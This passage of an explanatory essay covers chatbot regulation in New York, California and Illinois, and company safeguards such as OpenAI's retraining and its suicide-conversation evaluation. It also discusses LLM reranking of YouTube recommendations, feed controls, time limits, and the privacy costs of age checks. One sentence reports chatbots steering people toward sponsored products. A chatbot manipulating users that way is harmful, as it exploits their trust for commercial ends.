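American states have moved faster than Congress on chatbots. Since November 2025, New York has required makers of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind users at least every three hours of continuous use that they are not talking to a person. California's law, in force since January 2026, also requires a procedure for suicidal users. If a company knows a user is a minor, it must suggest a break every three hours and take steps to prevent sexually explicit material. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. In 2025, Illinois banned companies from offering AI therapy without a licensed professional.

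There is not yet good evidence on what these laws achieve, though a helpline number at the right moment may well save someone. The weakest part looks like the reminder every three hours that the chatbot isn't real. Most users of companion apps already know they are talking to software, and warnings and labels did little to reduce the influence of chatbots that steered people towards sponsored products. People who turn to a chatbot because they have nobody else may also find the reminders painful.

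Companies have also acted, usually under pressure from lawsuits. Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025 and began predicting ChatGPT users' ages so that likely minors get a more restricted version. It also retrained its model with advice from clinicians. OpenAI then tested the model on difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, using software to grade the replies. The new version behaved as the company wanted 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous one. A 9% failure rate is still high for conversations of this kind, and the test did not measure how the replies affected users.

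### Changing the feed itself

Some remedies change what people see on a platform without requiring them to leave it. Hiding hostile posts made X users feel slightly warmer towards the other party, and the altered feeds that Stray and colleagues tested slightly reduced polarisation over several months.

An LLM can reorder recommendations in this way when given a short written instruction. Ghasemian and colleagues also told their three LLMs to keep YouTube's recommendations relevant to each viewer while broadening the range of views and demoting conspiratorial or extreme videos. All three put far fewer such videos near the top than when told only to personalise. Their lists matched viewers' interests less closely than purely personalised lists, but more closely than YouTube's own order. The test used recorded viewing histories and nobody watched the new lists, so it cannot show whether people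 would have been better informed or would have searched for the demoted videos. Somebody also has to decide what counts as extreme, and a government or an owner with strong opinions could give the LLM a very different instruction.

Users can also try to correct their feeds, but the buttons for this often don't work well. In 2022 the Mozilla Foundation studied more than 22,000 volunteers who had installed its browser extension. YouTube's "Don't recommend channel" button prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations, and "Not interested" prevented 11%.

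Time limits seem to work better when users set them themselves. TikTok gave teenagers a default limit of 60 minutes a day, which they could override with a passcode. Their average use fell from 108.5 minutes a day to 107, according to internal documents quoted in a lawsuit by Kentucky. In an experiment with about 2,000 American adults, Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song found that people who could set their own limits cut their use of the most tempting apps by 16%. But these adults had volunteered for a study of their phone use, so they may have been more willing to cut back than TikTok's teenagers, who had not asked for a limit.

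### What the safeguards cost

An age limit on social media takes away opportunities to speak and socialise along with any harm. In the Australian survey, a small proportion of children said they found it harder to communicate or felt less connected, while others reported better relationships and less pressure. Losing access could be serious for a gay teenager in a small town whose only sympathetic friends are online. Reddit has challenged the Australian law in the country's High Court, arguing that it restricts political discussion. American judges have at least temporarily blocked several state limits on minors' access to social media because of the constitutional right to free speech.

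Age checks also intrude on privacy, for adults as well as children. If a service has 100 million adult users and its software mistakes 3% of them for minors, three million adults have to prove their age, typically with a selfie or an identity document. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord said that hackers had obtained images of about 70,000 users' identity documents, submitted mainly to appeal against decisions about their age. Australian law tries to limit this risk by requiring platforms to offer an alternative to government ID and to destroy the data afterwards. Software that estimates age from someone's conversations avoids documents, but it infers a personal fact that the user did not state, which privacy law is meant to restrain.

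Some remedies may come too late. Switching off X's ranked feed had no detectable effect on users' politics, perhaps because they kept following the same accounts. The DSA's feed without profiling may therefore help new users more than people who have used the ranked feed for ten years. A platform could help long-term users by listing the accounts they followed because of a recommendation and offering to remove them. Researchers could test this by making the offer to a random half of users.
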